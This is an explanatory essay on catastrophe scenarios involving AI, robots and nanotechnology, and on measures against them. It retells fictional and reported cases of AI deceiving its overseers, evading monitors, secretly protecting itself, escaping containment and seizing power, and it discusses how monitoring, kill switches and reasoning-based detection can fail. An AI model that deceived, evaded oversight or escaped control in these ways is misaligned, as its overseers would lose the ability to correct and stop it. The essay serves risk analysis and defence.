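*AI 2027* is also fiction, but it is much more specific about politics. An American company, OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 doing its research at about 50 times human speed. Staff find signs that Agent-4 has been lying to them. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 and gather power for it.

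Agent-5 becomes the most useful adviser anyone in Washington has ever had. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The armed forces let Agent-5 take over more and more of their work. By the end of 2028, factories it directs produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that really serves the two AIs. In 2030, when the robots no longer need people, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

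*AI 2027* describes Agent-5 using ordinary lobbying and office politics, and argues that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe, since Agent-5 also has to deceive the systems that monitor it for more than two years. But *AI 2027* is right that Agent-5 has an easier job than a spy would, because the people it has to persuade already want to use it.

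The plot depends on at least five human decisions: to keep using Agent-4, to refuse the pause, to give the AI a military role, to waive the usual rules for its factories, and to let the robots spread into populated areas. If each decision independently had an 80 per cent chance of favouring the AI, all five would do so about a third of the time. But the decisions are linked, because fear of falling behind China drives most of them. A government that made the first mistake would therefore probably make the others too, and one treaty with China could change several of the decisions at once.

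Today's systems are less capable than Agent-5. The *International AI Safety Report* of early 2026 concluded that they could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. To do so, an AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the Hugging Face break-in and before GPT-6.2 Astra got through the UK's hardest simulated network, so its assessment of AI's ability to get into systems is the most out of date.

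### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the world without any AI trying to take it. They think economies and governments serve people tolerably well today largely because those systems can't run without people.

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms pay most people because they need their work, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, people may still vote and shop, but firms and governments will have much less reason to give them what they want.

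Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar income instead of by taxing its citizens. Such governments have less need to listen to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also have less need to listen, and it might have automated police as well.

They expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Young people have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI will soon do. Laws could protect human work, but the companies that profit from AI would have the money to lobby against those laws and influence public opinion.

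This could happen without people becoming poorer at first. Suppose that people's income is 90 per cent of the world's total and grows by 3 per cent a year, while income that AI systems control grows by 30 per cent. After about nineteen years, people would be 75 per cent richer, but their share would have fallen to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people can no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

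In this account, the AI has to be better value than people at nearly all work, but it doesn't need hidden goals, a talent for deception or a means of escape. People make a great many choices, most of them sensible. For example, a hospital buys a better diagnostic system, or a minister asks an AI to draft a bill. Nobody holds a vote like the one in *AI 2027*, so changing any single decision would not have prevented the outcome.

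If people own the AI companies, directly or through the state, they receive the income in the example above, and their share never falls. A government also does not necessarily abandon citizens it does not need. Norway had been a democracy for generations before it found oil, and it still is one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians seek their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people still staff the governments that pay pensions and count votes. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive oil wealth, but no country has tried to maintain them after most human work had lost its value.

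Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have usually met with some. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and similarly, fear of AI could cause upheaval before the AI is capable of much harm.

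Jedlička is surely right that there would be conflict, but whether the opposition succeeded would depend largely on when it came. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, so a general strike by people whose work machines already do would hurt hardly anyone. People would have to act while they still had something to withhold, which is when the harm they were opposing would be hardest to see.

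### A coup with very few people

Taking over a country has always required the help of many people. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for such help, even in established democracies.

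They describe three ways it could happen. A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later act on their maker's orders. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to become too powerful for anyone to oppose.

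For a coup, the AI has to be able to do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, and it has to obey. It needs no goals of its own, because humans supply the ambition and decide to let one person command so many machines without a check. In one respect a coup is easier than Sable's takeover, since a president or company head starts with legal authority, money and staff. Making AI obedient could also increase the danger, because an AI that does exactly what its owner asks is more useful for a coup than one that might object.

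In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the government brings in outside researchers, who catch the AI's misalignment, and OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that does what it is told. A small committee of company leaders and officials then has power over everyone. The committee mostly uses this power well, but nothing forces it to.

A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and cannot easily use other people to control it. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, the plotters would already have removed the officers and officials who might have stopped it.

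### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

None of these routes has to end in extinction. RAND examined extinction separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The scientist was Michael Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's paper about robots, and who described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

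The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. It examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or a deliberately altered climate, three dangers often considered existential. It did not estimate probabilities or consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

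The team concluded that even launching all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would send up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's finding that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

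Disease was harder to dismiss, and the team could neither rule it out as an extinction risk nor determine whether it was a likely one. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 2.7 million. This calculation doesn't account for the survivors' need to find one another. Isolated communities would also cut themselves off, so the AI would have to reach them another way.

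The team reached its starkest conclusion about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, though it adds that AI's role is unclear. The hypothesis therefore came closer to failing than the report's sceptical tone suggests.

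According to the report, an AI would need four things for any of these plans to work: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and enough self-sufficiency to kill the remaining people after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

### Control first, extinction later

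The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied that RAND had overlooked the possibility that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory in order to rule it. When the Germans bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 people by the Observatory's count, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI might likewise need only enough force to make resistance seem pointless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

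The Dutch example is weaker than it seems because Germany already had an army in the country and afterwards ruled largely through Dutch officials. Its control was also temporary, since other countries kept fighting and eventually drove it out. An AI would need something like that army and those officials before it could accept a surrender. For its control to last, it would also have to leave no rival able to reverse it.

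Still, prior control would change most of RAND's requirements:

| What RAND says an AI needs | If it tries to kill everyone without ruling them | If it already holds decisive power |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Essential | Not essential, since indifference could be enough |
| Control of key physical systems | It has to gain this during the attack | It already has this |
| Persuasion and concealment | Essential until nobody can stop it | Needed mainly beforehand, to gain power |
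| Self-sufficiency | Essential once society collapses | Still essential before the last people die |

The first row matters most. RAND's report says that in its three scenarios, extinction would be plausible only if somebody intended it. But an AI in full control might use farmland for data centres and solar panels, as the AI in *AI 2027* begins to do, and people could die out because too little land was left to feed them. Humans have unintentionally driven many animal species extinct in this way.

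The Observatory is therefore right that RAND's findings are a poor guide to what could happen after an AI takeover, which RAND never claimed to have studied. But the Observatory's reply does not show that taking control would be easy. An AI would first have to get past governments, rival AI systems and the people who control the power supply. RAND's findings still count against scenarios in which a weak AI escapes and kills everyone the next day.

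*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humans would die out.

The Observatory also objected that RAND examined only three dangers, when a superintelligence might find others. That is true, although no study could examine a weapon that nobody has thought of. RAND did, however, leave out one weapon that people had already imagined.

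### Grey goo with a designer

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could kill everyone with nanomachines. *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 essay, describes one version as a lower bound, because he thinks a real superintelligence would probably find something better. The AI designs proteins that form a crude nanofactory, and people make the proteins without knowing what they are for. The nanofactory builds tougher machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, and then kill everyone at the same moment.

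The proposal combines two of the scenarios that people usually treat separately. Its machines resemble Freitas's grey dust, but they would attack people directly instead of blocking sunlight, so far fewer of them would be enough. They would not have to eat the biosphere, so the waste heat that limits grey goo would hardly matter.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw little reason for anyone to build the runaway replicators of the grey goo scenario. A superintelligence indifferent to human welfare might have one if it wanted to remove people as an obstacle, and the difficulty of the engineering might not deter it.

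The plan begins with proteins in water, where Smalley accepted that precise chemistry is possible. It then has to move from proteins to diamond-like solids, the step that he and Drexler argued about. Yudkowsky chooses the harder material because its bonds are much stronger than the forces that hold a protein in shape, so a machine made of it could tear living cells apart.

The most detailed criticism is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* by titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. titotal traced the term "diamondoid bacteria" to a Twitter post of September 2021 and guessed that Yudkowsky had coined it to make nanobots seem more real. The research behind the term concerns diamond mechanosynthesis, in which a tip presses reactive molecules into place to build up diamond. titotal consulted Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who has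 tried to do this kind of chemistry in the laboratory.

Most of that research consists of computer simulations, and the few experiments are modest. In 2003, for example, a team in Osaka used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. Nobody had used such methods to build even a small piece of diamond, let alone a machine, and titotal doubted that an AI could quickly get from there to a working nanofactory.

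Some readers took the article as an attempt to refute the whole case for AI risk. titotal replied that it was meant to examine only one proposed weapon. An AI that could not make diamondoid machines might still take control by lobbying, as Agent-5 does.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky's plan assumes that a superintelligence could work out most of the design by reasoning alone. He often recalls that critics used to ask how any AI could predict the shape a protein folds into, and that they stopped asking after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, did it in 2020. That was a striking success and saved a great deal of laboratory work.

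AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out by experiment over half a century. No comparable set of experimental results exists for diamond mechanosynthesis. A system could learn from simulations instead, but exact quantum calculations quickly become impossible as the number of atoms grows, and a model trained on approximate calculations inherits their errors.

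Blind design is also very sensitive to small errors. Suppose that a machine depends on *n* new reactions and that the AI predicts each one correctly with probability *q*. The chance that the whole design works the first time is

qⁿ

If an AI has to predict 50 reactions, its chance of getting them all right is about half of one per cent when its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent when they are right 99 per cent of the time. If it can test each reaction separately, and try again when one fails, it would need about 56 tests at 90 per cent accuracy. A laboratory would therefore help a good but imperfect AI far more than one that is almost never wrong.

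AI has greatly reduced the laboratory work needed to design antibodies, but has not eliminated it. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery used an AI model to design antibodies for 52 targets and tested no more than 20 designs for each. About 16 per cent of the designs attached to their target, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for earlier computer methods. The researchers still had to make the designs to find out which ones worked.

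The same year, FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, reported that its Robin system had proposed an existing eye drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. The AI chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and people did the laboratory work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent, but it took six rounds of experiments with more than 36,000 mixtures.

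These systems choose better experiments and complete them faster, and the work in 2026 shows that they need less human labor to do it. But they still relied on experiments, and they worked in fields with good data and reliable equipment, which diamond mechanosynthesis lacks.

How much time a faster thinker saves depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project, and an AI thinks *k* times as fast as people while the experiments take as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

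1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose a research programme would take people thirty years, with four-fifths of that time spent on thinking and the rest on experiments. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need six years for the experiments. It could shorten this by running experiments in parallel and skipping uninformative ones, but not where one experiment depends on the result of another.

Even *AI 2027*, which expects very rapid progress, includes a limit of this kind. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed, are equivalent to about 15 million researchers. They speed up progress in AI methods only about fiftyfold, because OpenBrain does not have enough computing power for their experiments. Nanotechnology experiments would need microscopes, vacuum chambers and materials, which are harder to copy than software.

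None of this proves that a superintelligence could not do it. Yudkowsky can argue that nobody knows how well such a mind would predict chemistry, and the result of the *qⁿ* formula would change greatly if its predictions were nearly always right. But an AI that needed even a few years of experiments would also need well-equipped laboratories for that time, and people who either supplied them or failed to notice. An AI that had already taken control would have the laboratories and the time, so nanomachines seem more likely to follow a takeover than to cause one.

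## What could stop each one?

Engineers can try to prevent each danger through design, operators can try to detect it early, and if both fail, people have to fight it. Grey goo is the easiest of the three to prevent through design, because hardly anyone needs a machine that gathers its own raw materials from its surroundings. AI is the hardest, because customers pay for most of the abilities that would make it dangerous.

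### Replicators with no plans of their own

In February 1999, Drexler and at least eleven others met in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for machines that nobody could build yet. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) dates the first public version to 14 June 2000, about two months after Joy's essay came out. Joy contributed to a late draft and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

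The main rule, in the words of the Foresight Institute, is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The group suggested that designers could make a replicator need an artificial fuel, or a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working in the wild. They could also set a date on which it shuts down, or route its control signals through the whole device so that a broken-off part would do nothing.

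Another suggestion was to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A faulty copy would then almost certainly not work at all, so natural selection would have nothing to act on.

The most thorough safeguard against grey goo is to keep the blueprint out of the replicating machines. In the broadcast architecture, the description that each of von Neumann's machines would carry and copy stays in one central computer that people control. The computer sends instructions to many small constructors at once, for example as pulses of pressure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that Merkle, one of its authors, called such constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. They can still build more constructors, so their numbers can double, but a constructor that drifts away from the transmitter gets no more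 instructions and stops.

Living cells do something similar. The nucleus keeps the genes and sends instructions as RNA to as many as ten million ribosomes, which hold no plans themselves. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, broadcasting instructions also makes the constructors smaller and simpler, and lets the operator switch them all to a new product by changing the broadcast. A safeguard that also simplifies the machine is more likely to survive commercial competition than one that only adds to the cost.

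These safeguards work much better against accidents than against sabotage. Someone who wants grey goo can build a machine that carries its own plans and doesn't need the vitamin. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), a later version of the guidelines, admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. Jacobstein thought defending against such people might require constant monitoring and an artificial "immune system", much as Freitas had proposed.

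The Foresight group argued against banning the whole technology, on the grounds that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds wrote that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way around. The link is weak, because the missiles came nearly seventy years later and the law had not stopped the British government from doing its own research.

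The 99.99 per cent argument also counts against the group's own main rule, because anyone willing to ignore a ban on nanotechnology would ignore a ban on foraging replicators too. The better argument for a narrow rule is that it hinders honest researchers very little and leaves them free to work on defences. Freitas and Merkle compare it to the law on explosives, which lets anyone buy a road flare but keeps plastic explosive for specialists.

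The guidelines had little effect on legislation. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible, according to a somewhat regretful account in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The guidelines also remain untested, because nobody has yet built a replicator.

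### The equivalent for robots and AI

A central computer could also plan the robots' movements and broadcast the instructions to them, and a robot that lost the signal would stop. This would keep a single robot from wandering off, but the robot scenario depends on many robots acting together, and a broadcast would make that easier. Whoever seized the transmitter would command every robot at once. RAND's proposals for robots, such as narrow software and limits on strength, are safer in this respect because they restrict each machine separately.

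Putting the intelligence on board also has practical advantages. A walking robot that has to wait for a signal may fall over, and a drone that needs one is useless when the enemy jams the signal. However, robots already depend on "vitamins" of a sort, since they cannot make their own chips, bearings or magnets. Nobody planned this dependence as a safeguard, and companies will gradually remove it as they automate their suppliers.

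For AI, the nearest thing to a broadcast architecture is a model whose weights never leave the developer's computers. A customer's program sends text to the model and carries out the instructions in its reply, but has no intelligence of its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked this way, so they stopped when their runs on OpenAI's computers ended.

However, the central computer in Merkle's design only sends out plans that people wrote, whereas with AI it runs the model that might be misaligned, and that model writes the plans. If the weights get out even once, this arrangement ends permanently. Developers also cannot easily give a model a termination date, because anyone who has the weights can run them with software that ignores the date.

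The deeper difficulty is that people want AI to be general. A nanofactory that makes chairs works just as well without the ability to digest leaves. But an AI that can find flaws in a company's software for programmers to repair can also find them for a criminal, and one that can run a project for a month without help can also carry out a long plan that its owner would not like. A developer could sell separate models for separate jobs, each with only the skills it needs, but customers pay for a general model partly because they do not know in advance what they will ask of it.

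In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests limiting AI systems' agency, their capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. A system that only answered questions could still be very useful. But Bengio sees no clear way to stop other people from building dangerous systems, even if researchers know how to build safe ones. His example is Auto-GPT, the free program that turned a chatbot into the agent ChaosGPT. Jacobstein found the same gap in the rules for nanotechnology, but it matters more for AI because less restricted systems are often more profitable.

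### What a delay costs

Until somebody acts, replicators keep doubling, as they did in Drexler's bottle. The table shows how much they would multiply during delays of one hour and eight days if nothing slowed them before their food or targets ran out. Eight days is roughly the time in July 2026 between the agents first running code on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own alarm going off.

| What multiplies | Doubling time | After one hour | After eight days |
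|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's smallest replicator | 100 seconds | 69 billion times as many | Food has run out |
| Drexler's replicator | 1,000 seconds | 12 times as many | Food has run out |
| AI copies in Palisade's simulation | 53 minutes | 2.2 times as many | Targets have run out |
| The Toronto team's AI worm | 30 hours | 2 per cent more | 84 times as many |
| Robot factories | 1 year | Under 0.01 per cent more | 1.5 per cent more |

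Heat and distance would considerably slow the processes in the first two rows, but the order would probably not change. No committee could meet in time to decide on a response to the fastest replicators, whereas a week's delay in noticing robots would hardly matter. AI falls in between, so an alarm that works within an hour is much better than one that takes a week.

Freitas and Merkle were more relaxed about responding to nanotechnology accidents. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* they compare it to firefighting, which progresses from the kitchen extinguisher to sprinklers, fire engines and fleets of aircraft, and they expect the response to nanotechnology to be "equally effective". But firefighters have learned from many small fires, and there have been no small outbreaks of grey goo to learn from.

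### Halting a training run

AI companies have begun to build ways to detect and stop unwanted actions by their models, mostly after something went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted, which a short test would tend to miss.

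In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its largest training run and, for two weeks, stopped one kind of training on the models it was preparing to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not pass this on to customers, but a rival without such monitoring could do a fifth more work for the same money.

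According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test. The rule is sensible because it requires staff to stop when in doubt, but it will be expensive if the monitor is often wrong. For example, a hypothetical monitor that checked 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce ten false alarms daily, and staff might soon learn to dismiss them.

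Anthropic, by contrast, said that its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Neither company stopped developing new models.

OpenAI soon had to pause training again. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company resumed training its most capable models on 1 October.

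OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. During research, training runs without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

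The 35 seconds are the least important part of the delay, because under the August procedure nearly an hour could pass between the first detection and the order to stop. Palisade's agents needed about that long to set up a copy on another machine, so making the stop automatic is a bigger improvement than making it faster, at least for a model that reaches the internet. Neither change helps with behaviour that the monitor never detects, and a halt order can't stop a copy already running on computers that OpenAI doesn't control.

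Detection relies partly on reading what a model writes as it reasons. Research by Anthropic and others has shown that this text does not always accurately reflect the model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

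### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

If a rogue AI got loose, governments would have to respond without knowing much about it. RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, beginning in the spring of 2025, to find out what officials would want to do and what they would lack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Despite the name, most of the action takes place on computer networks, and robots are only some of the machines the attacker controls.

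Each of the four runs lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. In total, 17 players were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's most senior national security advisers, and a RAND facilitator chaired as the national security adviser. RAND set the story 12 to 18 months in the future and told the players to assume that technology and politics had otherwise changed little.

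In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

The second half was set a week later. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and that no person controlled them. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. The players had to reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to do next.

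In the first half, almost everything depended on who the players thought had done it:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's part in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to pre-empt further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks everywhere before it spreads further | Essential partner |

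These plans conflict, because a government cannot easily send its fleet towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on shutting down networks. If it wrongly blames China, it makes an enemy of the country whose help it needs most and gives the AI time to spread. Waiting for better evidence also gives the AI time. A capable AI might plant evidence against China, although the exercise did not include this.

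The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and settled on strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In all four runs, players also wanted the government to get better at tracing AI attacks quickly.

The difficulty is realistic. If OpenAI's alarm took eight days to flag the company's own agents, a government could easily take a week to identify agents that nobody admits to owning.

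### What the players found missing

The players' most basic problem was not knowing what they could switch off. They wanted to shut down only the infected machines, but they doubted that the government could, because it would need to know which systems were in use and how to reach the companies that made or ran them, many of them foreign. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, since a hijacker might disable a software switch. Two of the groups worried about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

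They also lacked people who could analyse a captured AI model and work out what it was doing. Most of that expertise is in private companies. In the second half, players wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and whether anyone could talk to it, but had no way to find out. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet services it planned to use to coordinate the response.

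Other requests included backup systems for finance, food and health care; ways to deter hostile countries from taking advantage of the crisis; and a prearranged private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI. Players disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

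All four groups wanted to counterattack in the second half but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

RAND's script partly explains that last judgement. The AI was already everywhere when the players learned of it, so they had no chance to catch it early. A wish list drawn up in two hours also does not show that its items would work. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and planned to repeat the exercise with some of the missing tools supplied. The exercise's most useful result is the conflict between the plans, which would arise even with a much weaker AI.

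### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who helped run the exercise, examined the more drastic counterattacks in a separate RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed that the AI threatened catastrophe and had spread, or was about to spread, around the world. He considered only measures with global effects that the United States might take quickly and alone.

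One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimetre long and destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

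It would also take a great many weapons. If each covers an area *a* with a strong enough pulse, and the target is a fraction *f* of the world's land area *A*, the number needed is

N = fA / a

Vermeer estimates that the electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, and puts the Earth's land area at 150 million. Covering a tenth of the land would take 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulses might also damage power grids more than computers, and an AI with shielded robots or backups could recover before people did. Vermeer notes that cutting off the electricity to known targets would do less harm.

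Shutting down the internet may be gentler, but it would be hard because its designers built it to survive the loss of its parts. Vermeer considers stopping the system that networks use to exchange routes for traffic. That would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are American, but most lookups would keep working for about a day because many other computers keep copies of the directory. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

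The remaining approach is to disconnect the internet's cables. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks join, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest would still travel over private links and satellites. Any shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

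Even a partial shutdown might be useful against a self-copying AI, because a very slow connection can carry short messages but cannot transfer a model's weights quickly. At one megabit a second, a 54-gigabyte model would take five days to transfer. That would greatly slow the spread of new copies, though the old ones could still coordinate. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also suffer from the slow connections.

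Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. His RAND colleague Edward Geist suggested "digital vermin", simple programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs. The vermin would have to adapt faster than a capable AI could remove them, and if their makers gave them a kill switch, the rogue AI might find and use it. The alternative is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

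A worm called Welchia, released in August 2003, was a crude version of this defence. It removed another worm, Blaster, from the computers it entered and installed the patch for the flaw that Blaster used. It was programmed to delete itself after a set date. But its search for new machines flooded networks with traffic, including the US Navy's, and for some of them it was as disruptive as Blaster.

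A hunter/killer program might need the same independence as a rogue AI to beat it, and then its makers could lose control of it as well. But they could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could steal. Vermeer thinks this software is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative.

He concludes that a country acting alone at short notice would probably fail, so prevention and agreements made in advance matter more. Somani and colleagues similarly recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures before an incident, and that governments help protect model weights. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, because they do not reach the whole world. For an AI that can run only on large clusters of processors, these may be the best measures available. But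 whoever used them would need to know where the clusters are and have an arrangement with their owners, and RAND's players had neither for the machines they wanted to switch off.

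## How likely are the three scenarios?

The value of precautions against each scenario depends partly on how likely that scenario is. None of the three has ever happened, so nobody can work out their likelihood from past cases. People can only guess, and most of the guesses concern AI.

### Nanotechnology and AI side by side

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes filled in an informal questionnaire. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median guesses for the chance of each disaster before 2100, including these three:

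| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to end humanity, and more likely to cause a smaller disaster. They thought AI was as likely to cause extinction as to kill a billion people. They seem to have assumed that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would also kill everyone else.

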